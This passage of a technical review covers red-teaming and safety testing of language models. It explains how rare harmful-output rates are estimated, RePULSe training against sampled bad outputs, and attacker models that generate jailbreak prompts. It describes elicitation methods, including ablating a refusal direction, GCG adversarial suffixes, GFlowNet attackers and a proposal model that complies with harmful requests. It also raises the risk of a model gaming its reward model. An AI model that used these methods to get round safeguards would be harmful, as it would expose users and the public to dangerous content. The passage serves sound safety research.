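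The scores in the table depend on exact samples, so every target there was common enough to sample exactly. For a harder version of the toxicity target, which used the tenth power of the classifier's probability, Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples and could only show an example story.

### Estimates for larger models

Angell and colleagues used an untrained proposal to estimate failure rates for the five models that they had also sampled 10,000 times per query. They computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, and partly removed it while the model was writing to make refusals less likely. They also tried switching back to the unmodified model after a certain number of tokens, which keeps later tokens from adding to the spread of the weights. They chose the combination of settings with the smallest KL(σ‖q),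 estimated from weighted draws on a tenth of the StrongREJECT queries, and used the same proposal for all of a given model's queries.

With 1,000 draws per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling, and that it can estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. The method also needed fewer draws for sycophancy and hallucination, each tested on 20 leading questions, and the reduction was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

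The comparison becomes less informative as failures become rarer. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. Even ten failures in 10,000 draws are compatible with true rates from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues also excluded queries with no failures in the ordinary draws, which probably left only about 18% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion distorts the comparison, because a query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if one of its draws happens to fail, and its reference rate is then at least ten times too high.

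They then used the method to measure how much wording matters, testing 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 queries. Paraphrasing often changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording to 0.0015 for the worst paraphrase. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates fail more often. It can't confirm a rate as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and a proposal that missed most of the failures on a query would also produce a very low estimate. The true effect of wording could therefore be smaller than the estimates suggest, although the high estimates alone show that some harmless-looking paraphrases are risky.

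Yang and colleagues studied rarer events by choosing ones whose rates they could establish independently. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 128 draws from the trained proposal gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. This is rough, but 128 ordinary draws would almost certainly have contained no such event. They also report that a competing method, which changes finished texts step by step in search of the event, never found events with verified rates below about one in 100,000.

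These results are good evidence that importance sampling works on language models when the event is easy to define. For harmful text from large models, the evidence so far is limited to rates high enough for ordinary sampling to roughly check.

### Failure rates over random prompts

Wu and Hilton sample prompts and keep the model deterministic. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. A failure meant that the model output a particular next token, the target token. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and distribution to find the true rates, then chose up to 256 rare target tokens for each combination. Each estimation method could make roughly 65,536 model calls per estimate, too few for random sampling to find most of these failures even once.

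Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts. One uses gradients to find which prompt tokens make the target token more likely and samples them more often, treating each position independently. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk (the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm), so it can account for combinations of tokens.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations, without having to find a triggering prompt. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final activations on 65,536 random prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which makes about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token. If the token appears only when both parts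 are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 prompts, the sample would contain about 6.5 unusual cases of each part, and so about 43 artificial activations that produce the token. Dividing by 4.3 billion gives 10⁻⁸, the correct rate if the parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true rate is P and the estimate is Q, the loss is P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1, so it depends only on the ratio of P to Q and penalises underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. The table shows the average losses, including the loss for a constant, which is the best single guess for all the tokens of a distribution.

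| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an underestimate by a factor of about 4 or an overestimate by a factor of about 11. For a loss of 2.62, the factors are about 5 and 36. So even the best method on the largest model was only moderately better than a constant guess. The results also varied a lot between distributions, with the random walk's loss on the four-layer model ranging from 0.55 to 2.30.

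The scores are somewhat better than the methods would achieve in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. They did this partly because the loss is undefined for estimates of zero. A developer who doesn't know how often a model fails would have no true rates to fit the formula to.

Importance sampling outperformed extrapolation, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for a trigger can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. In their experiments, the weak point of quadratic logit decomposition was its independence assumption. More samples improved the method, but it leveled off while still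 worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu discuss both problems, noting that uncorrelated parts need not be independent and that a few extreme values dominate language models' activations. In practice, these problems mostly make extrapolation overestimate the probability of rare events. Their alternative sets a series of intermediate score levels and multiplies the conditional probabilities of getting from each level to the next. For example, eight steps that each succeed one time in ten give a rate of 10⁻⁸, although no single step is rare. This method helps only if the score rises gradually on the way to the failure, which twisted SMC also requires.

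### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer usually wants to know the risk that a model will fail on prompts nobody has tested yet. Jones and colleagues estimate this risk by extrapolating from the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities.

They convert each elicitation probability e into a score, s = −log(−log e), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large s the following holds approximately:

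log(share of queries with a score above s) = a · s + b

The method fits a and b to the ten points and extends the line. On this line, −log e for the worst of n queries is a power of n.

Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst has 10⁻⁶. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4 between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, so each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. If the worst query's probability had been about three times higher, at 10^(−3.5), the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 6.4%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to the particular evaluation set.

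To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test, occurred in 34% of cases with the method and 72% with the log-normal one.

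Other quantities were easier to forecast. For the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the log-normal method. For the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, the average error with 1,000 evaluation queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model with a new system prompt was to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

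Most of the misuse forecasts are for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a single pass through the model is enough to compute it. The real elicitation probability covers every harmful answer and is much higher. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, sampling hundreds of answers per query takes a lot of compute, and it can't measure failure rates below about 1 in 500. They suggest using importance sampling instead, and a learned proposal could help with that.

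Angell and colleagues have since tried the combination. They estimated failure rates for all 7,725 paraphrases, used 30% of the paraphrases as the evaluation set, and predicted the probability that the worst query in the remaining 70% would exceed a given failure rate. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every query in the 70% had other wordings of the same request in the evaluation set.

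Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may start to use it in new ways. Their largest test also covered deployments only about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude, with its slope still fitted to the same ten points. Any kind of failure the proposal misses would also lower the elicitation probabilities at those points, and the error would carry over to the forecast.

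## Training the model against the outputs found

Training a model on the samples used to measure its failure rate can help lower that rate. RePULSe, which Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, trains the proposal q and the model under test p together, so that q keeps supplying bad outputs while p learns to avoid them.

### One training step

For each prompt in a batch, a step of RePULSe goes as follows:

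1. Draw a few outputs from q.
2. Score them with the reward model, compute their importance weights for the tilted target σ, and scale the weights to sum to one.
3. Update q towards the target by contrastive twist learning.
4. With the same outputs and weights, estimate the direction that would make the target's outputs more probable under p.
5. Draw a fresh set of outputs from p and compute the ordinary REINFORCE update.
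6. Move p's parameters along the REINFORCE direction and against the direction from step 4.

The parameters of p therefore move in the direction

(average over y from p of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)) − α · (average over y from σ of ∇ log p(y | x))

α sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced average reward too much, and lower ones left too many bad outputs.

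A model with only two replies shows why the second term matters. Suppose the bad reply has probability ε and scores ten points below the good one. On average, REINFORCE pushes the log-odds of the bad reply down by 10 · ε · (1 − ε). The penalty pushes them down by α times the difference between the bad reply's share of the target and ε. If that share is 90% and α is 0.1, the two pushes are about equal when the model fails once in a hundred draws. When it fails once in a million, the REINFORCE push has shrunk to 0.00001, while the penalty's push is still 0.09. (For the bad reply to keep its 90% share at that failure rate, β has to be about 1.6.)

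The tilted target also gives weight to some replies on every prompt, so when a prompt has no bad replies, the penalty falls on the worst of the acceptable ones. This may partly explain why large values of α hurt average performance.

### Why the first penalty backfired

Zhao and colleagues first tried a seemingly more careful penalty, applying REINFORCE to the draws from the target with the average reward of those draws as the baseline. The results were poor, and the four replies used earlier (A good, B mediocre, C bad, D worse) show why.

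At β = 2, the target consists of about 86% D and 14% C, with an average reward of about −5.7. C's reward of −4 is above that average, so the update makes C more probable. The upward push on C is about 0.24, and the downward push on D is almost the same size. The model therefore moves probability from D, the worst reply, to C, which is still bad but less so. In the experiments, p quickly learned to write low-reward outputs, though not the lowest.

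A higher baseline fixes this. If the baseline is p's own average reward, about 3.6, then C and D both fall far below it and both become less probable. Zhao and colleagues show what raising the baseline from b₁, the target's average reward, to b₂ does to the update:

average over σ of (r − b₂) · ∇ log p = average over σ of (r − b₁) · ∇ log p − (b₂ − b₁) · average over σ of ∇ log p

The last term is the plain penalty, so a high baseline amounts to adding that penalty to the original update. RePULSe keeps the penalty and drops the other terms. In preliminary tests, using p's average reward as the baseline worked about as well as the plain penalty. The importance weights already give good outputs drawn from q almost no influence, so using the baseline to avoid penalizing them should make little difference.

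### Other penalties, and where the probability goes

Unlikelihood training, an older way to suppress unwanted text, minimises −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p here is the model's probability for that token. Each step lowers the token's log-odds by p, while the plain penalty lowers them by 1 − p. Unlikelihood training therefore acts strongly on tokens the model often writes and hardly at all on rare ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that unlikelihood training might work faster early in training but would probably do worse on rare failures, and they leave the experiment to others.

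The difference is large in the earlier example, where the model begins 99% of its replies with "Sorry" and one in a thousand of those then turns bad. If the proposal finds one of these bad replies, the plain penalty pushes "Sorry" down by 0.01 and the bad turn by 0.999, whereas unlikelihood training pushes "Sorry" down by 0.99 and the bad turn by 0.001. Unlikelihood training would therefore mostly teach the model to stop apologising, even though half of the replies that begin with "Sure" are bad.

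Neither penalty controls which outputs gain the probability that the bad ones lose. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) combined each penalty with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens and tested the result on two datasets. With the plain penalty, repeated words became 17 times as common on one dataset and 38 times as common on the other. Unlikelihood training put stray double question marks into 1.1% and 5.4% of the outputs.

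They propose aiming instead for a specific distribution, the one closest to the original model in KL divergence among all those that never produce the unwanted outputs. To get it, they set the unwanted probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. For the four replies, C and D would drop to zero, A would rise from 90% to 90.9%, and B from 9% to 9.1%, which keeps the ten-to-one ratio between A and B.

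Their method, targeted negative training, applies this rule one token at a time. A person or a classifier marks the bad tokens in the original model's outputs. At each marked position, the developer takes the original model's next-token probabilities, sets the marked token's probability to zero, rescales the rest, and trains the new model to match the result. At every other position, the new model is trained to match the original. These targets are exact because a language model computes the probabilities of all next tokens in one pass. Developers can also add new bad examples later, in any order, because setting one token's probability to zero does not interfere with doing the same for another.

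It would be hard to use this method directly in RePULSe, whose reward model scores whole outputs and doesn't say which token was at fault. Zhang and colleagues assume that an unwanted phrase is unwanted from its first token, which is reasonable if good alternatives begin differently. Harmful and harmless replies often share an opening. If ψ*(u) is the chance that a reply beginning with u ends badly, the minimal update for whole outputs gives the next token v the probability

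p(v | u) · [1 − ψ*(uv)] / [1 − ψ*(u)]

In the example, the probability of "Sure" would fall only from 1% to about 0.5%. Setting it to zero would also remove every good reply that begins with "Sure". A developer would need good estimates of the twists to apply the exact rule. A learned proposal approximates the twists, so combining the two methods seems worth trying. The proposal could also supply bad outputs that the original model rarely generates.

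RePULSe limits the damage less precisely. Its REINFORCE term rewards good outputs, and in the larger experiments a KL penalty also keeps p close to the original model.

The penalty can also be part of the reward itself. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) deals with unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. Its simplest reward is 0 for an output that contains a forbidden pattern and 1 for any other. A refusal therefore gets the same reward as a useful answer, so a second version adds a bonus for not refusing. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each output with others drawn for the same prompt. Under the simplest reward, if no output in a group contains a forbidden pattern, they all get the same reward and the group produces no update, so rare failures are again hard to train away. Unlearning methods typically assume that the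 developer knows in advance what to remove, whereas RePULSe finds its targets by sampling.

### A test with an exact failure rate

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe in a setting small enough to compute the failure rate exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. The failure rate is then

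P(first token bad) + Σ P(first token) · P(second token bad | first token)

where the sum runs over all first tokens that are not bad. Computing it takes about 50,000 passes through the model, one for each possible first token.

PPO and REINFORCE reduced the failure rate quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. This is the pattern that the scarcity argument predicts. (The paper presents its results as plots, without tables of the values.)

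Outputs with equal rewards could still differ in quality. Near the end of training, p typically wrote outputs like "member member", which the classifier scored well and nothing in the reward discouraged. The proposal wrote "member" followed by a vulgar word. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty. Weights of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, but a weight of 10 made p's outputs much more varied, with continuations such as "world leader" and "college professor". At that weight, RePULSe still reached lower failure rates than REINFORCE with a transformed reward at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty), across three training runs with different random seeds.

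### Two larger tests

The main experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of harmful requests from a red-teaming dataset and ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on other prompts from the same sources.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
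| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Prompts per update | 50 | 20 |
| Draws per prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test prompts | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Training time per seed | about 2 GPU-hours | about 16 GPU-hours |

The experiments compared RePULSe with four alternatives. The first two were plain PPO and plain REINFORCE. The third was REINFORCE with a transformed reward, which subtracts α · exp(−βr) from each reward r. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the rewards 4, 0, −4 and −6 become about 3.7, −1, −7.3 and −12, so the worst outputs count for more. The fourth was RePULSe without a learned proposal, which used samples from p to approximate the target.

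Each RePULSe step draws one set of samples from q and another from p, and takes roughly twice as long as a step of the other methods. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of draws. RePULSe went through the training prompts twice and the others four times, so RePULSe made half as many updates to p. The batch sizes in the table imply 800 updates for RePULSe and 1,600 for the others in the smaller setting, and 2,000 and 4,000 in the larger one.

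In both settings, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the trained model's average return and its failure rate than the alternatives did when failure rates were low. Replacing the failure rate with the average return of the worst outputs (the worst 0.01% in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3% in the larger one) gave a similar result.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the methods after equal numbers of updates to p, with two passes for each. RePULSe's lead was larger in this comparison and clear in both settings. But RePULSe also used about twice as much computation, so the comparison with equal draws is the better guide to whether the method is worth using.

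The same tail percentages suggest failure rates of around one in 10,000 in the smaller setting and three in 1,000 in the larger, because Zhao and colleagues chose 0.01% and 0.3% so that the outputs in each tail would have rewards similar to those below the failure threshold. In the smaller setting, each seed's test of 50,000 draws would then contain only about five bad outputs, or 50 over all ten seeds. The larger setting would have about 30 per seed and 150 in total. Random counting error alone would be about 14% and 8% of these totals, so the tests can detect substantial differences between methods but not small ones. Both failure rates are also far above one in a million, the case that motivates the method.

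### What the learned proposal contributes

Comparing RePULSe with the version that draws from p isolates the value of the learned proposal, because both use the same target and penalty. RePULSe outperformed that version in both settings, even though that version made twice as many updates to p.

The likely reason is that p's own draws seldom include anything bad. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, five draws contain a bad output about 0.05% of the time, and at three in 1,000, four draws contain one about 1.2% of the time. Because the weights for each prompt sum to one, the penalty has its full strength even when none of the draws is bad, and it then falls mostly on the lowest-scoring acceptable reply. A proposal that produces bad outputs more often would direct much more of the penalty at them. The paper gives examples of the proposal's draws but doesn't report how many scored below the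 threshold, so it's hard to say how much more often the proposal produced bad outputs.

With exact averages, drawing from p would be equivalent to a reward transformation. Zhao and colleagues show that the combined update is REINFORCE with the reward

r(x, y) − (α / Z(x)) · φ(x, y)

where φ is the factor that defines the target. For a threshold target, Z(x) is the failure rate, so a bad output on a prompt that fails once in a million draws would lose α times a million points, and one on a prompt that fails once in ten draws would lose only α times ten. Every prompt that can fail gets the same total penalty, however rarely it fails. The transformed-reward baseline leaves out Z(x), so it puts less pressure on prompts with rare failures.

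This comparison also shows what kind of advantage RePULSe can have. Suppose the KL penalty has weight λ and p₀ is the model before training. Among all models with a given failure rate, the one with the highest return is proportional to

p₀(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − c · 1[r(x, y) < η]) / λ]

for some constant c. This is also the optimum for REINFORCE with c subtracted from the reward of every bad output. With perfect training, no method could beat that simple baseline, including RePULSe. In real training, however, the baseline runs out of bad outputs to learn from long before it reaches its optimum. Zhao and colleagues tried the baseline in the smaller setting, where it performed about as well as the exponential transformation.

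Removing failures also need not lower the average return much. If the model with the highest return fails at rate ε, removing all its bad outputs and rescaling the rest lowers the return by about λε, provided that the model doesn't fail very often on any one prompt. With λ = 2 and ε = 0.3%, the drop is 0.006 points. So when a strong penalty noticeably reduces the average return, most of the loss must come from good outputs that the penalty affects by accident. A more precise penalty might improve the method more than a better proposal would.

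### The check with adversarial suffixes

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the trained models resist attack. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for a suffix to a harmful request that makes the model likely to begin a compliant answer. They chose ten held-out prompts by hand and ran the search for 250 steps on each, using a ten-token suffix. They then drew 1,000 outputs for each attacked prompt and counted the attack as a success if any output scored below the threshold.

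According to Zhao and colleagues, RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate compared with the baselines. In the larger setting, the improvement came at higher values of α. With only ten prompts, each trained model's success rate can change only in steps of ten percentage points. The confidence intervals measure variation between training runs on the same ten prompts, so they don't show how the result would vary with other prompts.

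The test may also partly measure ordinary failures. A model that fails on 0.3% of draws has about a 95% chance of producing at least one bad output in 1,000 draws, even without a suffix. The model probably fails more often on harmful requests than on the average prompt. Running the same 1,000 draws on the ten prompts without suffixes would show how much of the difference comes from resistance to the attack.

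### Conditions that favoured RePULSe

RePULSe makes fewer updates to p than the baselines do, so it does best when further updates would achieve little. Zhao and colleagues used strong KL penalties so that limited training would come close to convergence. Under those conditions, training the baselines for four passes instead of two improved them only modestly. With weaker penalties, training took longer to converge. RePULSe could still beat baselines trained for two passes, but it was far behind those trained for four.

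Zhao and colleagues expect that RePULSe would also perform best with weak KL penalties if training ran long enough. The two-token test supports this, since RePULSe performed best there with no KL penalty. But a developer whose model is still improving quickly would probably do better to use the computation for ordinary reinforcement learning first, and train a proposal once progress slows.

A more serious weakness is that, in both larger settings, the reward model used to train p also determined which test outputs counted as bad. If p learned to write harmful text that the reward model scored just above the threshold, the measured failure rate would fall without any gain in safety. All the methods share this problem, but RePULSe may be more exposed to it because it concentrates training on whatever the reward model scores lowest. The two-token test is a partial exception because a word list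 defined failure and a classifier supplied the reward. Scoring the existing outputs with a second reward model, or having people read them, would be an inexpensive check.

Output length also limits the evidence. In the smaller setting, p learned to answer harmful requests with a polite remark and a disclaimer about being an AI. Outputs were limited to 20 tokens, which usually ran out before the sentence ended, so the test can't show whether a harmful answer would have followed. With 100 tokens, the larger model recognisably refused such requests and still answered ordinary ones.

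As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication and no test on a much larger model. The closest later work, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), uses a proposal distribution over responses to train a model that writes prompts, but leaves the model under test unchanged.

### Training on the worst few per cent

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also focuses on bad outcomes. Its most common objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the four replies, the overall average reward is about 3.6, but the worst 1% consists of C and D and averages −4.2. The goal of training on the CVaR at 1% would be to raise the −4.2.

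In one version, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) use the reward at the upper edge of the tail as the baseline. No outcome in the tail scores higher than this, so none becomes more probable. This avoids the flaw in the first penalty that Zhao and colleagues tried.

Optimising only the tail can lower the average reward. A model that always gave a dull reply with a reward of −1 would have a CVaR of −1, better than −4.2, but its average reward would fall from 3.6 to −1. RePULSe keeps the average reward in its objective for this reason. Luo and colleagues (2024) address the same problem by mixing a model trained on the tail with one trained on the average, though both are trained for high reward and neither learns to produce low-reward outputs.

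CVaR training also wastes samples. If the developer draws from p and keeps the worst 1%, 99 of every 100 draws contribute nothing. Greenberg and colleagues learn a sampler to reduce this waste, but according to Zhao and colleagues, that work only considers problems where the best sampler has an exact solution or where the developer can produce bad outcomes by adjusting some setting of the environment. With a language model, the developer has no such setting to adjust once the prompt is fixed. A learned proposal could be trained to sample the worst 1% instead, because the worst 1% is a threshold target with η set at a percentile.

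Zhao and colleagues used CVaR to evaluate their models but did not train a CVaR method for comparison. They describe the closest work on language models, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), as similar to their baseline that draws from p. If that is right, Chaudhary and colleagues' method should have the same shortage of bad outputs. An experiment would still be useful, because CVaR training would optimize only the tail, unlike the baselines they tested.

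### Keeping a model trained to be harmful

RePULSe leaves the developer with a second model that has learned to produce the outputs the first should avoid. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable version of this second model could do significant harm if someone released, stole or misused it. They argue that their own models are too small to be dangerous and that the likely benefits outweigh the risks.

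The argument that anyone could get a similar model by reversing the reward is a good answer to the worry that publishing the method helps attackers, but it is a weaker answer for a developer with a powerful model. A proposal that starts as a copy of that model can have all its knowledge and far fewer refusals, and a thief would get it without doing any training. Anyone who stole the main model could remove its refusals too, so the extra danger is greatest if the developer guards the proposal less carefully than the main model, for instance by sharing it with outside testers.

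The proposal generally becomes less harmful as p improves, but in Zhao and colleagues' examples from near the end of training, the proposals still complied with harmful requests that p had learned to decline. Users never need the proposal, so a developer could delete it after training and keep only the bad outputs it found, but would then have to train a new one for later tests. The stored outputs would still need protection, although unlike the proposal, they can't answer new requests.

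## Samplers that generate prompts

RePULSe samples bad outputs for prompts that the developer already has. Samplers that generate prompts instead use an attacker model to write them, and the model under test replies as usual. The tester scores each reply with a classifier and trains the attacker on the score. This training requires only the text of the replies, so a tester can attack a model without access to its token probabilities.

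Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning in 2022. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as the classifier's average probability that the reply is harmful, minus a KL penalty. The penalty keeps the attacker, q, close to its starting version so that its prompts stay readable. Such attackers tend to settle on a few prompts, as reward maximisers usually do.

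Hong and colleagues (2024) therefore added rewards for novelty. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the attacker gets a higher reward for a prompt that shares few words with its earlier prompts and whose embedding is far from theirs. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.) The attacker also gets a bonus for spreading its probability over many prompts. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

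### A target of harm times fluency

Lee and colleagues train the attacker to match a distribution over prompts. Its unnormalised weight is

σ̃(x) = h(x)^(1/τ) · f(x)

The factor f(x), the prompt's probability under the attacker before training, measures fluency. The factor h(x) is the geometric mean of the classifier's harm probabilities over the model's replies. The temperature τ sets how much harm counts relative to fluency. Lee and colleagues used τ = 0.1, which raises h(x) to the tenth power. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to build objects step by step, producing each object with probability proportional to a weight like this one. Here the object is a prompt and each step adds a token.

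This target strongly favours prompts that reliably elicit harmful replies. Lee and colleagues estimate h(x) from five replies. A prompt whose five replies all have a harm probability of 0.9 gets about 8,000 times the weight of an equally fluent prompt with four such replies and one at 0.01. A prompt that elicits a harmful reply once in a thousand draws will nearly always look harmless from five replies, so an output sampler is still needed to find its failures.

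Fluency can also outweigh harm. Lee and colleagues show two grammatical prompts with nearly the same high harm score but log-probabilities under f of about −83 and −26. The second gets more than 10²⁴ times the weight of the first. Even a harmless prompt with h = 0.01 and a log-probability of −26 would get roughly 100,000 times the weight of the first. The much larger number of long prompts than short ones partly offsets this, but an attacker that matched the target perfectly could still write a lot of harmless text.

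### The trajectory-balance loss

To fit the target, Lee and colleagues minimise the trajectory-balance loss:

L(x) = [log Z_θ + log q(x) − log σ̃(x)]²

Z_θ is a number that estimates the normalising constant Z and is learned along with the attacker's other parameters. If the loss is zero for every prompt x, then q(x) = σ̃(x)/Z_θ. The probabilities q(x) sum to one and the weights σ̃(x) sum to Z, so Z_θ must equal Z, and q is exactly the target distribution.

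Suppose there are only three prompts, A, B and C, with weights 6, 3 and 1. The weights sum to Z = 10, so the target probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose also that an attacker writes A two-thirds of the time, B one-third of the time and C once in a billion prompts. With Z_θ = 9, its loss is essentially zero on both A and B. If it learned only from its own prompts, it would almost never sample C, where its loss is large.

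When all the training prompts come from the attacker itself, the average gradient of the loss is

2 · (average over x from q of log[q(x) / σ(x)] · ∇ log q(x)) = 2 · ∇KL(q‖σ)

The term with Z_θ vanishes because ∇ log q(x) averages to zero. A GFlowNet that trains only on its own prompts therefore makes the same mode-seeking fit as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues note that the two approaches are equivalent for sequences. In practice, the GFlowNet has the advantage that it can train on prompts from any source without importance weights, because the loss is zero on every prompt when the attacker matches the target distribution.

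Lee and colleagues use this freedom for replay. About half of the training prompts come from a buffer of earlier prompts and their scores. The attacker writes the other half, sometimes with its probabilities sharpened or flattened to vary the search. Once C is in the buffer, each replay produces an error of about −18.5 and a large update that makes the attacker more likely to write C. But the attacker must first find C. *DiveR-CT* describes this as a "chicken and egg" problem, because matching the target gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack.

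The learned Z_θ can make training unstable. If Z_θ were 100 in the example, even a perfectly matched attacker would have an error of log 10, or about 2.3, on every prompt. Each update would then lower the probability of whatever prompts were in the batch. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid this by comparing prompts in pairs:

[(log q(x₁) − log σ̃(x₁)) − (log q(x₂) − log σ̃(x₂))]²

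The unknown log Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero only when the attacker matches the target, provided the attacker gives every prompt nonzero probability. As with trajectory balance, a low loss on the attacker's own prompts is only weak evidence that the attacker matches the target on prompts it rarely generates.

The full method found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the GFlowNet baseline, and 92% of its attacks succeeded. The pairwise loss was only one of three changes. The method also ignores pairs whose scores differ too little to distinguish from noise, and it replaces the fluency factor with a cut-off that rejects any prompt whose least probable tokens are too improbable. The cut-off removes gibberish without making one readable prompt 10²⁴ times as likely as another.

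### Retraining on the best finds

Lee and colleagues add a second stage to correct the balance between harm and fluency. From the prompts the GFlowNet generated during training, they keep those with a harm score above 0.7 and a log-probability under f above −100. They then discard the trained GFlowNet and train the starting attacker on the kept prompts, using standard language-model training.

All the kept prompts now count equally, including the two whose weights differed by a factor of 10²⁴. Ordinary training on text is a mass-covering fit, so it heavily penalizes the new attacker for missing any kind of prompt in the collection. However, how often the attacker generates a prompt no longer reflects the prompt's weight σ̃(x), which makes it harder to estimate a failure rate from the attacker's samples.

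### Results against Gemma-2b-it

Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters as the attacker, and first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful requests from existing datasets. A prompt succeeded if the Llama-Guard classifier gave the prompt and reply a harm probability above 0.5. The table shows success rates for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and for untrained GPT-2 with five example attacks in its instructions.

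| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Gemma-1.1-2b-it | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-70b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, no training | 18.31% | 17.47% | 25.48% | 20.34% | 7.71% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 90.81% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 12.28% | 43.64% | 13.21% | 4.59% |
| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.16% | 77.16% | 66.63% | 52.01% | 22.94% |

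REINFORCE had the highest success rate against Gemma-2b-it, at 98.45%, but its prompts were nearly identical to one another. They also worked on Mistral-7b, but on none of the other nine models that Lee and colleagues tried. The test had found roughly one failure, though a developer who saw only the success rate might think it had been thorough.
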